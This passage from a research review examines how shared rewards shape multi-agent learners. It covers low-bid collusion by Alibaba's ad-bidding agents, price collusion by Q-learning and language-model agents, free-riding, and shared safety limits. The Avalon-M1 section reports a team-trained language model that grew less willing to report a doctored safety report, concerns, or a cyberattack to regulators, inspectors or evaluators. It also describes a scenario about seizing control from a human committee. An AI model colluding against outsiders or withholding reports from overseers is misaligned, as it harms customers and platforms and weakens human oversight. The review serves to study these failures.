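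The team reward improved the allocation of impressions and lowered bids, but for different reasons. A selfish agent with 70% of the money bid aggressively and took roughly two thirds of the value, including impressions that were worth more to the other agent. With a team reward, impressions mostly went to the agent that valued them more. That improvement doesn't depend on low bids, since bids of 10 and 6 produce the same winner as bids of 10 and 0. The agents bid low because every payment left the team with less to spend on later impressions.

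Wen and colleagues call the total value won "social welfare", but it leaves out the platform. Auction theory justifies this because a payment only moves money from an advertiser to the platform, so it cancels out when both are counted. The total is therefore a fair test of whether the right ads win, but it cannot be used to detect collusion.

For the same reason, an inclusive reward protects a platform less well than it protects a victim of pollution. Suppose the agents' payoffs did subtract what they pay, and the designer gave the platform's revenue a weight of w. The agents would then maximise

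value won − (1 − w) × payments

At any weight below 1, the agents still gain by keeping prices down. At a weight of 1, the payments disappear from the formula, so the agents have no reason to bid either low or high. A designer who wants to protect revenue needs a weight above 1 or a separate limit.

The comparison with selfish agents may also overstate the platform's loss. Because the selfish agents' reward ignored payments, they had no reason to leave money unspent. If values and payments are in the same units, they paid 69 to 85 for impressions worth 56 to 58, so part of the lost revenue was overpayment that a careful advertiser would have avoided.

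A larger test used six hours of records from Alibaba's search auctions in November 2020. Training an agent for each of millions of advertisers was impractical, so Wen and colleagues grouped them by whether they wanted clicks, purchases or additions to shopping carts, and trained one policy for each group. With equal budgets, the team reward brought no visible benefit to the advertisers (104.3 against 104.1 for selfish bidders, well within the spread between runs), but revenue dropped by 23%. With unequal budgets, welfare rose by about 3% and revenue fell by 38%.

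Whether such a change counts as a success depends on whose gains are counted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an earlier system, which Alibaba tested in February 2018 with 1,000 competing ads. Each agent's reward was the value of its own sales plus the total for all advertisers. If that total includes the agent's own sales, the welfare weight on every other advertiser is 0.5. The survey presents the shared term as a cure for independent learners, which bid up one another's costs and reduce their own gains, but those costs are revenue for the platform.

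### Sharing the reward according to bids

MAAB tries to keep the better allocation of ads without the low prices. Its first component divides the total value won in each auction according to the agents' bids:

agent i's reward = total value × exp(bᵢ/τ) ÷ Σ exp(bⱼ/τ)

Here bᵢ is agent i's bid, the sum covers all agents, and τ is the temperature. Suppose two agents bid 3 and 1. At a very high temperature each gets half the total, which amounts to a team reward. At τ = 4 the higher bidder gets 62%, and at τ = 1 it gets 88%. As τ approaches 0 the higher bidder gets everything. This is the selfish reward, because the higher bidder also wins the auction.

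The temperature determines when an agent gives way. Take two agents that can bid anything from 0 to 5, with τ = 4. The one that values the impression less can match its rival's bid, let the rival win the tie and collect half of the rival's value. Or it can try to win, and if it bids 5 against 0 it collects 78% of its own, smaller value. Giving way is sure to be the better choice only if its value is below about 64% of the rival's. (The general formula that Wen and colleagues print for this threshold has its numerator and denominator swapped, but the inequality they derive it from gives this figure.)

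An agent that gives way profits most by bidding as high as it can without winning. This helps the platform, because the losing bid sets the price. But the agents' shares depend only on the difference between their bids. If both lower their bids by 1, from 3 and 1 to 2 and 0, their shares stay the same and the platform collects less. The rule rewards each agent for bidding more than the other, but it does not stop both from lowering their bids together.

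In a test on the Alibaba records, a temperature of 2 recovered about four fifths of the revenue that the team reward had lost. Revenue was 74.8, compared with 79.3 for selfish bidders and 57.5 for bidders with a team reward. Welfare was 101.2, compared with 99.6 for selfish bidders and about 102 for bidders with a team reward.

### Minimum bids that exist only in training

The second component of MAAB is a minimum bid, or "bar". If an agent bids below its bar during training, its reward for that auction is zero. The bar plays no part in the auction itself, so a low bid can still win. Wen and colleagues remove the bars after training. A reserve price, by contrast, is a minimum that the auctioneer enforces against every bidder.

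A bar can be a fixed number or one chosen by a second learner, the "bar agent". Each bidder has its own bar agent, which sees what the bidder sees and picks a bar for every auction. If the bid reaches the bar, the bidder receives its share of the reward and the bar agent receives the price paid in the auction as its reward. Otherwise, both get nothing. Bar agents are meant to push the bars up while bidders try to keep them down, until each bar settles just below what its bidder is willing to bid.

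Wen and colleagues compared the versions with unequal budgets and more money in total than in the tests above. Bids again ran from 0 to 5, and the figures are means and standard deviations over three runs:

| Bar during training | Welfare | Platform revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104.0 ± 3.3 | 99.6 ± 18.2 |
| Fixed at 1 | 104.5 ± 1.4 | 114.3 ± 17.1 |
| Fixed at 4 | 99.3 ± 0.4 | 164.9 ± 1.3 |
| Learned | 103.9 ± 1.2 | 134.6 ± 8.2 |

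The learned bars raised revenue by 35% with no noticeable loss of welfare. The fixed bar of 4 raised it by 66%, but welfare fell by 4.5%, probably because bids limited to between 4 and 5 can't differ much to reflect which agent values an impression more. These results are good evidence that bars prevent low bidding, but much weaker evidence that the bars need to be learned, because the comparison leaves out fixed bars of 2 and 3, one of which might have done just as well.

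It is also unclear why the learned bars work. Only the bids determine the price, so with the current bids fixed, a bar agent has no incentive to raise its bar. Doing so does not increase the payment in that auction, and the agent risks losing its own reward if the bidder falls short. Raising the bar helps only later, if the bidder learns to bid more, and the bar agent's reward does not connect that gain to the earlier decision. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the reward scheme behind the bars needs further study, though their concern is how fast the bar agents learn.

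Wen and colleagues then ran the complete system on 1% of the traffic on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, from January 30 to February 3, 2021. Compared with selfish bidders, MAAB raised welfare by 4.6% and lowered the platform's revenue by 3.9%. Each of the three groups of advertisers gained between 4% and 5%. The trial was short, and they give no measure of day-to-day variation. But revenue under MAAB was also lower than under selfish bidders in the offline tests, by 7% with equal budgets and 19% with unequal ones. The bars and the temperature rule reduced the platform's loss but did not eliminate it.

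Unlike the bystanders in earlier experiments, this outsider could protect itself. Alibaba ran the auctions, collected the payments and trained the agents that bid for the advertisers. This created a conflict of interest, because Alibaba could gain at the advertisers' expense. The comparison of bars includes no selfish bidders, so it does not show whether a bar of 4 restored competitive prices or pushed them higher. An advertiser whose agent trained under that bar would pay more and get less, and could not easily tell.

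### A revenue floor that became a penalty

*Multi-Agent Cooperative Bidding Games for Multi-Objective Optimization in e-Commercial Sponsored Search* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes MACG, another Alibaba project, which was designed to protect outsiders. Some advertisers on Taobao let the platform bid for them, while others set their own bids. A team reward for the enrolled advertisers could severely harm the rest, so MACG's objective includes the sales of all advertisers, enrolled or not.

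The non-enrolled advertisers also protect the platform, since their bids keep prices up even if every enrolled agent bids low. Guan, Wu and colleagues point out that this protection weakens as more advertisers sign up. They therefore added a floor under revenue:

total payments ≥ η × total sales

where η is a reasonable share of sales for the platform to take. They argue that collusion would also hurt advertisers in the end, because a platform that earns nothing from better bidding has no reason to provide it.

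In this form the floor is a limit like those described earlier, except that it protects an outsider's income instead of capping harm. The training program did not enforce it. It scored each candidate policy against the platform's existing bidding method:

overall score = sales ratio − 1 − |revenue ratio − 1|

If sales rise by 5%, the score is 0.02 whether revenue falls or rises by 3%. Guan, Wu and colleagues penalise increases deliberately because they say advertisers dislike paying more, but this turns the floor into a penalty for any change in revenue. A large enough gain in sales can offset a loss of revenue, and the penalty has a fixed weight of 1, whereas a multiplier would keep rising while revenue was too low. If η is the platform's current share of sales and sales grow by 5%, the original floor requires 5% more revenue, but the penalty is smallest when revenue doesn't change.

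The rest of the training score rewards low payments. Each enrolled group's score is the ratio of its results (clicks, sales or additions to carts) minus the ratio of its costs. The program adds 1.2 times the lowest group score to the overall score. Suppose every advertiser pays 10% less and nothing else changes. The overall score drops by 0.1, but each group's score rises by 0.1, which adds 0.12. The combined score rises by 0.02, so the penalty alone would not prevent this collusion.

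A separate selection rule makes collusion harder. MACG learns by an evolution strategy, which tries thousands of slightly different versions of a small neural network on recorded auctions, keeps the best and varies them again. After the first round, it discards any version whose overall score, or lowest group score, is below the previous round's best. A version that cut payments by 10% would then need about 10% more sales to survive.

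The experiments don't show how well any of this worked. Guan, Wu and colleagues removed three parts of the system in turn: the network that bids for the common objective, the networks that bid for each group's own objective, and the one that balances the two. They kept the revenue term in every version, so they didn't compare the system with bidders that were free to collude. In a live test on 20% of search traffic over 15 days in September 2020, the overall score improved by 4.42% on average. That score combines sales and revenue, so sales could have risen by 4.42% with revenue unchanged, or by 7.42% while revenue fell by 3%.

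### Low bids in newer auction experiments

Researchers still worry about low bidding, and some now address it in the auction itself. *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) builds a test in which 48 advertisers bid against one another at the same time. The platform sells an impression only if the winning bid is at least 80% of the lowest winning cost in the original records. This floor is there because advertisers may collectively lower their bids, especially when rewards are sparse (here, when few impressions lead to a sale). Such a floor is simpler than a bar agent and keeps working after training. But the main results all come from auctions with the floor, so they do not show how far bids would have dropped without it.

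Some of what Yang, Lyu and colleagues call collusion may be bad bidding. Most of their agents learned from records of past campaigns, and each was rewarded only for its own advertiser's results. They did not train against one another, so they had no chance to learn that other agents would answer low bids with low bids. Agents using two of the methods spent only about 45% of their budgets when rewards were sparse, even with the floor, but 84% and 96% when rewards were plentiful. With sparse rewards, they may have seen too few sales to learn what an impression is worth.

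*On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies coordination as a service to advertisers. The coalition might be an agency's clients or one company's many campaigns. In every auction, the member with the highest value bids and the others bid zero. This is the same trick as in the opening example, except that the designer imposes it as a rule and the agents learn only how high to bid. Each member tries to win as much value as possible without paying more in total than that value.

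Guan, Zhang and colleagues prove that with common learning algorithms, and members whose values come from the same distribution, the coalition wins at least as much value in the long run as it would if its members bid separately. Their simulations report value and utility (value minus payments), so subtracting one from the other gives what the coalition paid per auction:

| Test | Value, separate bids | Value, coordinated | Payments, separate bids | Payments, coordinated |
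|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar bidders | 0.643 | 0.666 | 0.654 | 0.446 |
| Five different bidders | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.876 | 0.200 |
| Four bidders, real price data | 0.620 | 0.928 | 0.660 | 0.773 |

In the first two tests, the coalition paid 32% and 77% less for slightly more value. With the real price data, its payments rose by 17% because it won far more auctions. Members save money by not bidding against one another, and the algorithm uses the savings to bid more aggressively against everyone else. In this test, the harm fell largely on rival advertisers, who lost impressions they would otherwise have won. The effect on the platform is uncertain because the figures do not include what it earned when outside bidders won. The outside bidders also never changed their behaviour, although real competitors would have good reason to.

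### Selfish sellers and high prices

Agents can collude without a team reward. Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price every day. If both charge the high price, each earns 10, and if both charge the low price, each earns 6. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 and its rival earns 2. On any single day, a seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does.

But suppose each seller can see yesterday's prices and will respond to any price cut by charging the low price from then on. Undercutting then brings 15 once and 6 on every later day, compared with a steady 10. With a discount factor γ, keeping the high price pays if

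10/(1 − γ) ≥ 15 + 6γ/(1 − γ)

which holds when γ is at least 5/9, or about 0.56. Two sellers that care only about their own profits can therefore sustain a high price, and their customers are the outsiders who pay for it.

Economists have found that learning algorithms can discover collusive strategies. In a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, Q-learning agents that could not communicate, and were each rewarded only for their own profit, learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. More recently, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish and colleagues found that pricing agents built on language models also charged more than the competitive price, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected their prices.

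These results depend on what the agents can observe and how they learn. In MAAB's two-agent simulation, selfish bidders saw their own budgets but not their rival's past bids, so they had little chance to recognise and punish aggressive bidding. That may be one reason they did not learn to keep prices down by themselves. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) studies a different kind of learner, which avoids dominated actions, meaning those that do worse than some alternative whatever the others do. In the example, the high price is dominated on any single day, so a learner of this kind that judged each day separately would stop charging it.

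Sellers on a shopping site often set advertising bids as well as prices, so they could exploit shoppers through high prices and the platform through low bids. The simulations in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) extend the pricing experiments of Calvano and colleagues to this case. Each Q-learning seller chooses among 15 prices and 10 bids, and remembers every seller's last price but only its own last bid. If sellers learn to bid less, shoppers may benefit, because lower advertising costs can make it profitable to charge less.

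### Language models trained as a team

In November 2026, the company General Reasoning published an experiment on how a team reward affects language models outside the tasks they trained on. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 120 billion parameters to work as an organisation, in which one copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others. All the copies share one network, and training reinforces everything they write according to the whole organisation's result, with no attempt at credit assignment. The 147 training environments included software projects, research tasks and simulated betting.

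Zarov and colleagues then tested versions of the model from different stages of training in games it had not trained on. In one game, eight agents were split into two rival teams. Each agent could keep its tokens, give them to its own team, spend them against the other team, or put them in a pool that benefited all eight.

| Share of tokens | After 50 training steps | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
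| Spent against the other team | 56% | About 2% at steps 150–165, then 10–12% at steps 180–200 |
| Kept | 20% | 47–58% |
| Put in the pool for all eight | At most 1% | At most 1% |

Most of the remaining tokens went to the agent's own team, whose share also grew. The agents became less hostile to rivals, although a reward that counts only teammates might have been expected to have the opposite effect. They did not become more generous to outsiders, but gave themselves and their teammates the tokens they had been using to hurt the other team. What their tiny contributions to the pool mean depends on the payoffs. If a token in the pool did more good in total than one given to a team, the agents were passing up a benefit for everyone, including themselves.

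The model also became less likely to warn people outside the group. The agents did not collude in harm, but an outsider who relied on them for a warning would usually not have received one. In one scenario, engineers were under pressure to sign a doctored report about a product that could catch fire. At least 99% refused at every stage of training. The share who also told the regulator fell from 68% at step 50 to 36–38% at steps 165–170, then mostly recovered, and was 53% at step 200. In a second scenario, a group of agents could take control from a human committee, and none did. At step 50 the agents in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector, but from step 100 onwards they did so in at most 7% of runs. In a third scenario, about joining a cyberattack, reports to the people running the evaluation fell from 77% of runs to none.

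These changes occurred during training on a team reward, but the team reward may not have caused them. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, but they acknowledge that they did not test this. They also did not train a single agent on the same tasks with the same amount of computing power, so they cannot rule out that any long course of reinforcement learning might have similar effects. *s³* (2026), a related project that does compare its results with those of a learner trained alone, adds that the Avalon-M1 experiments do not separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of the earlier fine-tuning.

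## Who free-rides under each design?

An agent free-rides when it benefits from other agents' effort or restraint without contributing. This can happen when its reward is selfish and theirs are not, or when all the agents learn from the same reward and one ends up doing less of the work. When several agents share a limit on harm, each may use as much of the allowance as it can and leave the others to cut back.

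### A selfish vehicle in a considerate fleet

In the Ingolstadt traffic experiments, human drivers lost less time when the fleet's reward included the delay each vehicle caused. To run fewer simulations, Psarou and colleagues also tried including this delay in the rewards of only some vehicles, leaving the rest selfish.

They usually chose the most influential vehicles. Using 800,000 sampled combinations of routes, they calculated everyone's average total travel time when a given vehicle took each of its four routes. The more these four averages differed, the more influential the vehicle. In the results below, positive figures mean shorter journeys than before the fleet arrived:

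| Vehicles with the social term | Those vehicles | Selfish fleet vehicles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | +3.74% | −1.66% |
| Random 10% | +3.45% | +3.78% | −1.60% |
| Most influential 10% | −0.18% | +4.21% | −1.50% |
| Most influential 40% | +3.30% | +4.10% | −1.25% |
| Most influential 50% | +3.51% | +4.05% | −1.17% |
| All | +3.79% | – | −1.06% |

In the third row, the considerate vehicles gained nothing and the selfish ones gained more than 4%. This would suggest severe free-riding if the two groups differed only in their rewards, but they differ in other ways too. The influential vehicles might have done badly with a selfish reward as well, and Psarou and colleagues don't report how those vehicles did in the all-selfish fleet. The influence score also includes a vehicle's own travel time, so it may favour vehicles that have one very slow route among their options.

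The random 10% is a fairer comparison because the two groups should be alike apart from their rewards. The gap there was only 0.33 percentage points, or about two seconds on a ten-minute journey. Each group's result varied by about 0.7 points between seeds, so the gap is uncertain.

The larger groups also suggest that the choice of vehicles explains much of the gap. If the most influential 10% did just as badly when the next 30% also received the social term, those 30% must have gained about 4.5% for the whole 40% to average 3.30%, which is more than the selfish vehicles gained.

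None of these tests put a single selfish vehicle in an otherwise considerate fleet, which is where free-riding should be most tempting.

### How to read a Schelling diagram

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* does include a test of this kind, in the apple-picking game Commons Harvest. Willis and colleagues trained "defectors" with selfish rewards and "cooperators" with reward exchange. The defectors typically picked the last apple in a patch, while the cooperators were more restrained. The researchers then stopped all learning and ran every mixture of seven agents, from all defectors to all cooperators, for 225 episodes each.

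They plotted the results as a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The horizontal axis is the number of other players who cooperate. One line shows what an additional player earns by cooperating, and a second line shows what it earns by defecting. The earlier public goods game, in which seven players each have 1 dollar and the fund doubles all contributions, gives these points:

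| Other players who contribute | Earned by contributing | Earned by keeping the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.86 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 2.71 |

The vertical gap between the lines is the gain from defecting, which is always 0.71 here. Both lines slope upwards because every player benefits from the others' contributions. Everyone prefers full cooperation, which gives each player 2.00, to full defection, which gives each 1.00. In a stag hunt the lines would cross, because hunting the stag is the better choice only if enough others do it too.

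In Commons Harvest, an agent earned more by defecting than by cooperating no matter how many others cooperated, even when it was the only defector among six cooperators. The group's total harvest nevertheless rose with each additional cooperator. In Clean Up, even the defectors tended to clean the river, but they usually free-rode by waiting until it was dirtier.

The policies in each diagram came from one training run per type, and the cooperators could not learn to respond to a defector. The diagrams also describe the game without reward exchange. An agent that shares enough of its reward does better by cooperating, but it can still gain by leaving the agreement and defecting, so reward exchange works only if the agents cannot back out.

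### The full-time cleaner

Agents with the same reward can still divide the work unevenly. In a recording of Clean Up made before the agents began sharing rewards, three of the seven agents cleaned the river at the start of the episode. They left to pick apples as soon as some grew, and returned only when the apples had stopped growing. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full time. It picked no apples but received part of the reward for every apple the others picked.

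How much the cleaner earns compared with the other six agents depends on s, the share of its own reward that each agent keeps. Suppose the other six pick equal numbers of apples. If s is 1/7, all seven agents end up with the same amount. If s is 0.25, the cleaner receives 12.5% of the total and each picker 14.6%, so the cleaner earns 86% as much as a picker. This is a reasonable division of labour, and the cleaner is not free-riding either, since there would be few apples without its cleaning.

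But the cleaner earns this income only if the agents transfer their rewards. In many experiments, rewards are shared only in the training signal. In the most productive Clean Up group trained by Mohamed and colleagues, two agents did nearly all the cleaning and one of them earned nothing. Such a cleaner does well by its training reward, but if the apples were money and the agents had different owners, its owner would receive nothing.

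A group's total return does not show this, so Mohamed and colleagues also report Nash welfare, essentially the geometric mean of the agents' returns. It equals the average return when all agents earn the same and falls towards zero if any agent earns nothing. The most productive group averaged about 300 apples per agent but had a Nash welfare of only 70. The group that shared the cleaning equally had a Nash welfare of 270, the same as its average return.

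Agents could also share an unpleasant job by taking turns. Mohamed and colleagues tested this in a five-agent version of Escape Room, where three agents must take a penalty at the lever so that the other two can leave. In every group that learned to escape, the same agents took the penalty in every episode. The researchers then gave each agent a running record of everyone's estimated returns from past episodes, and reduced the weight on its own gains if it had been ahead. This spread the job around, but the group fell well short of its best possible total of 17 because the agents had no signal showing whose turn it was.

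### Preparing for a partner that stops working

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats free-riding as a problem partly because an agent that relies on a hard-working partner may fail with a different one. In the paper's games, an agent's payoff is a shared reward minus the private cost of its own effort. The paper measures free-riding between two players by δ, the difference between their expected costs at equilibrium.

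In one of their examples, both players receive 1 if at least one of them works, and working costs 0.4:

| Who works | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.6 and 1 | 1.6 |
| Both | 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 |

The total is highest when one player free-rides, because the second worker adds nothing. Having both work protects against pairing two players that have each learned to leave the work to a partner, in which case both get nothing.

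Because δ measures only the difference in effort, it also misses cases where everyone does too little. In another example, two robots push an object towards a target, and each is penalised for its own effort. At the ordinary equilibrium, each supplies a third of the force needed, so δ is zero, even though both would be better off if each supplied 40%.

The proposed remedy, strategic risk aversion, trains each agent against a partner that behaves somewhat worse than its current one. An adversary takes the partner's place and tries to lower the agent's payoff, but it incurs a penalty for departing from the partner's actual policy. A higher risk aversion τ reduces this penalty, so the agent trains with a less helpful partner.

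Qu and colleagues prove that risk aversion limits free-riding in two-player games where the shared reward treats both players alike and each player has finitely many actions. If the risk aversion τ is greater than C/δ², the players' efforts differ by at most δ in any equilibrium. The constant C depends on the game and on how much the players randomise. Halving δ therefore requires four times as much risk aversion. The intuition is that a free-rider loses a lot if its partner stops working, so a risk-averse player does some of the work itself.

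Risk aversion also makes the two robots push harder. Their payoffs rise until each supplies 40% of the force, then fall because they push too hard.

The main test of free-riding was a small kitchen game in which two agents share a reward of 1 for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot. Each agent receives a penalty of 0.2 for every move it makes, and the penalty for a collision is 2. Qu and colleagues trained agents 30 times with each method. With independent PPO, one agent always ended up avoiding movement while its partner did the work. When the researchers paired agents from different runs, they sometimes matched two free-riders, who got little done. With the researchers' own algorithm, SRPO, both agents contributed. They earned more than the PPO agents and did about as well with unfamiliar partners as with their training partners.

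In a game of tag, SRPO agents did slightly worse than PPO agents under training conditions but held up better with new partners.

Qu and colleagues also trained pairs of small language models to debate grade-school maths problems for three rounds. When they paired models of different sizes, the share of problems that both models answered correctly was higher with SRPO in all six combinations. The smallest improvement was from 60.5% to 62.2% and the largest from 71.1% to 84.8%. Trained models also answered more accurately when paired with an untrained partner, with the largest gain from 55.2% to 63.2%. These results are evidence that SRPO makes models more robust to poor partners, but they reveal little about free-riding because Qu and colleagues did not measure either model's effort in the debate.

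### When only some agents have a shield

A safety rule that applies to only some agents may let the others take advantage of them. Chatterji and Acar tested this with five agents in the Markov Stag-Hunt, giving the strong shield to anywhere from none to all of them. They also compared groups with separate networks, groups that shared the critic (the network that estimates future rewards), and groups that shared both the critic and the policy network.

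With every kind of sharing, groups caught more stags when more agents had shields. The effect was strongest when the agents shared both networks, in which case two shielded agents were enough to produce much more cooperation than in the other groups.

Shared parameters probably explain much of this difference. When all five agents use the same policy network, training the shielded agents also changes how the unshielded ones behave. But sharing alone does not produce cooperation. In a related test without shields, the agents that shared both networks did worst.

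Catches also increased when the agents had separate networks, but this does not show that the unshielded agents learned to cooperate. The shielded agents hunt stags themselves, so adding more of them should raise the total anyway. Chatterji and Acar report catches for the whole group, without separating shielded and unshielded agents.

The stag hunt is also a weak test of free-riding, because only the agents that take part in a successful hunt are rewarded. The same researchers' five-player public goods game is a better test. If the fund multiplies investments by 2.5 and divides the result equally among the five players, each coin invested returns only half a coin to the investor. An unshielded agent then earns the most by keeping its coins while the shielded agents invest theirs.

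In this game, the shield made an agent invest every time. When the average multiplier was between 1 and 5, cooperation and rewards rose with the number of shielded agents, and groups that shared both networks cooperated at least as much as the others. These groups also cooperated the most when the average multiplier was 0.5, although investing then makes the whole group poorer. This is good evidence that unshielded agents cooperated because they shared a network with shielded agents, not because they found it profitable. A designer who controls all the agents can prevent free-riding this way, but competing companies are unlikely to share a network.

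### Who cuts back under a shared limit?

When one limit covers several agents, each would prefer the others to cut back. Few experiments examine how self-interested learners divide this burden. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that agents in cooperative research on safe reinforcement learning usually have a common reward or aligned ones. Zheng and colleagues' agents also share one task reward, so none gains by taking more of the allowance for itself.

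Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, address the question directly. Each of their N agents has its own reward, from which training subtracts

N × λ × ρᵢ × shared harm

where λ is the usual multiplier and ρᵢ is agent i's share of the responsibility. The shares add up to 1. If they are equal, every agent faces the ordinary penalty of λ per unit of harm. An agent with a smaller share pays less for the same harm, so it has less reason to cut back.

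Cao and colleagues' method, LiRA, learns the shares during training. It makes several temporary copies of the agents, trains them briefly with the current shares, and estimates how changing the shares would affect the agents' total reward. It then adjusts the shares and continues training the real agents. Cao and colleagues prove that, in sufficiently well-behaved games, changing the shares can change the total reward while harm stays exactly at the limit.

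The clearest test involved three buildings that adjusted their cooling under a shared limit on electricity demand above a grid cap. With equal shares, the total comfort reward averaged −16,870. LiRA raised it to −14,510, and excess demand stayed just within the limit on average. In one run that Cao and colleagues examined closely, the changes relative to equal shares were:

| Building | Share of responsibility | Electricity used | Comfort reward |
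|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.5% | −37.6 kWh | +4,430 |
| 2 | 38.7% | −32.7 kWh | +480 |
| 3 | 21.8% | −18.9 kWh | −30 |

The buildings with the most responsibility also gained the most comfort. Under equal shares, Buildings 1 and 2 had often been too cold, so using less cooling saved electricity and made them more comfortable. They would have benefited from this even without a limit. The larger penalty therefore seems to have corrected their failure to learn to use less cooling more than it divided a real sacrifice among the buildings.

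Economic theory supports this reading. If the buildings affect one another only through the grid, charging them all the same price per unit of excess demand should maximize total comfort in a well-behaved game. Each building would cut back until saving another unit reduced its comfort by as much as the price, so shifting the burden between buildings would not raise the total. Unequal shares can help if agents affect one another in other ways or have not yet learned to respond well to the price.

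The result also depends on the settings. Cao and colleagues tried six variations on LiRA's main settings, and three of them gave a lower average reward than equal shares did. Each average came from only three seeds.

LiRA also had the highest average total reward in three other tests, but these are weaker evidence of who bears the burden. In Commons Harvest, the agents caused only about half of the permitted harm, so there was little burden to divide by the end of training. With four simulated cars, the total reward was 29% higher than with equal shares, but the results varied widely across six seeds. With 400 agents managing inventory, the improvement was under 1%, and the agents still exceeded one of the two limits.

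LiRA maximises the total reward, so it can give most of the responsibility to whichever agent loses the least reward by cutting back, without compensating it. Independent owners would then have a reason to overstate how much reward their agents lose by cutting back. Cao and colleagues did not test agents that try to influence their shares in this way.
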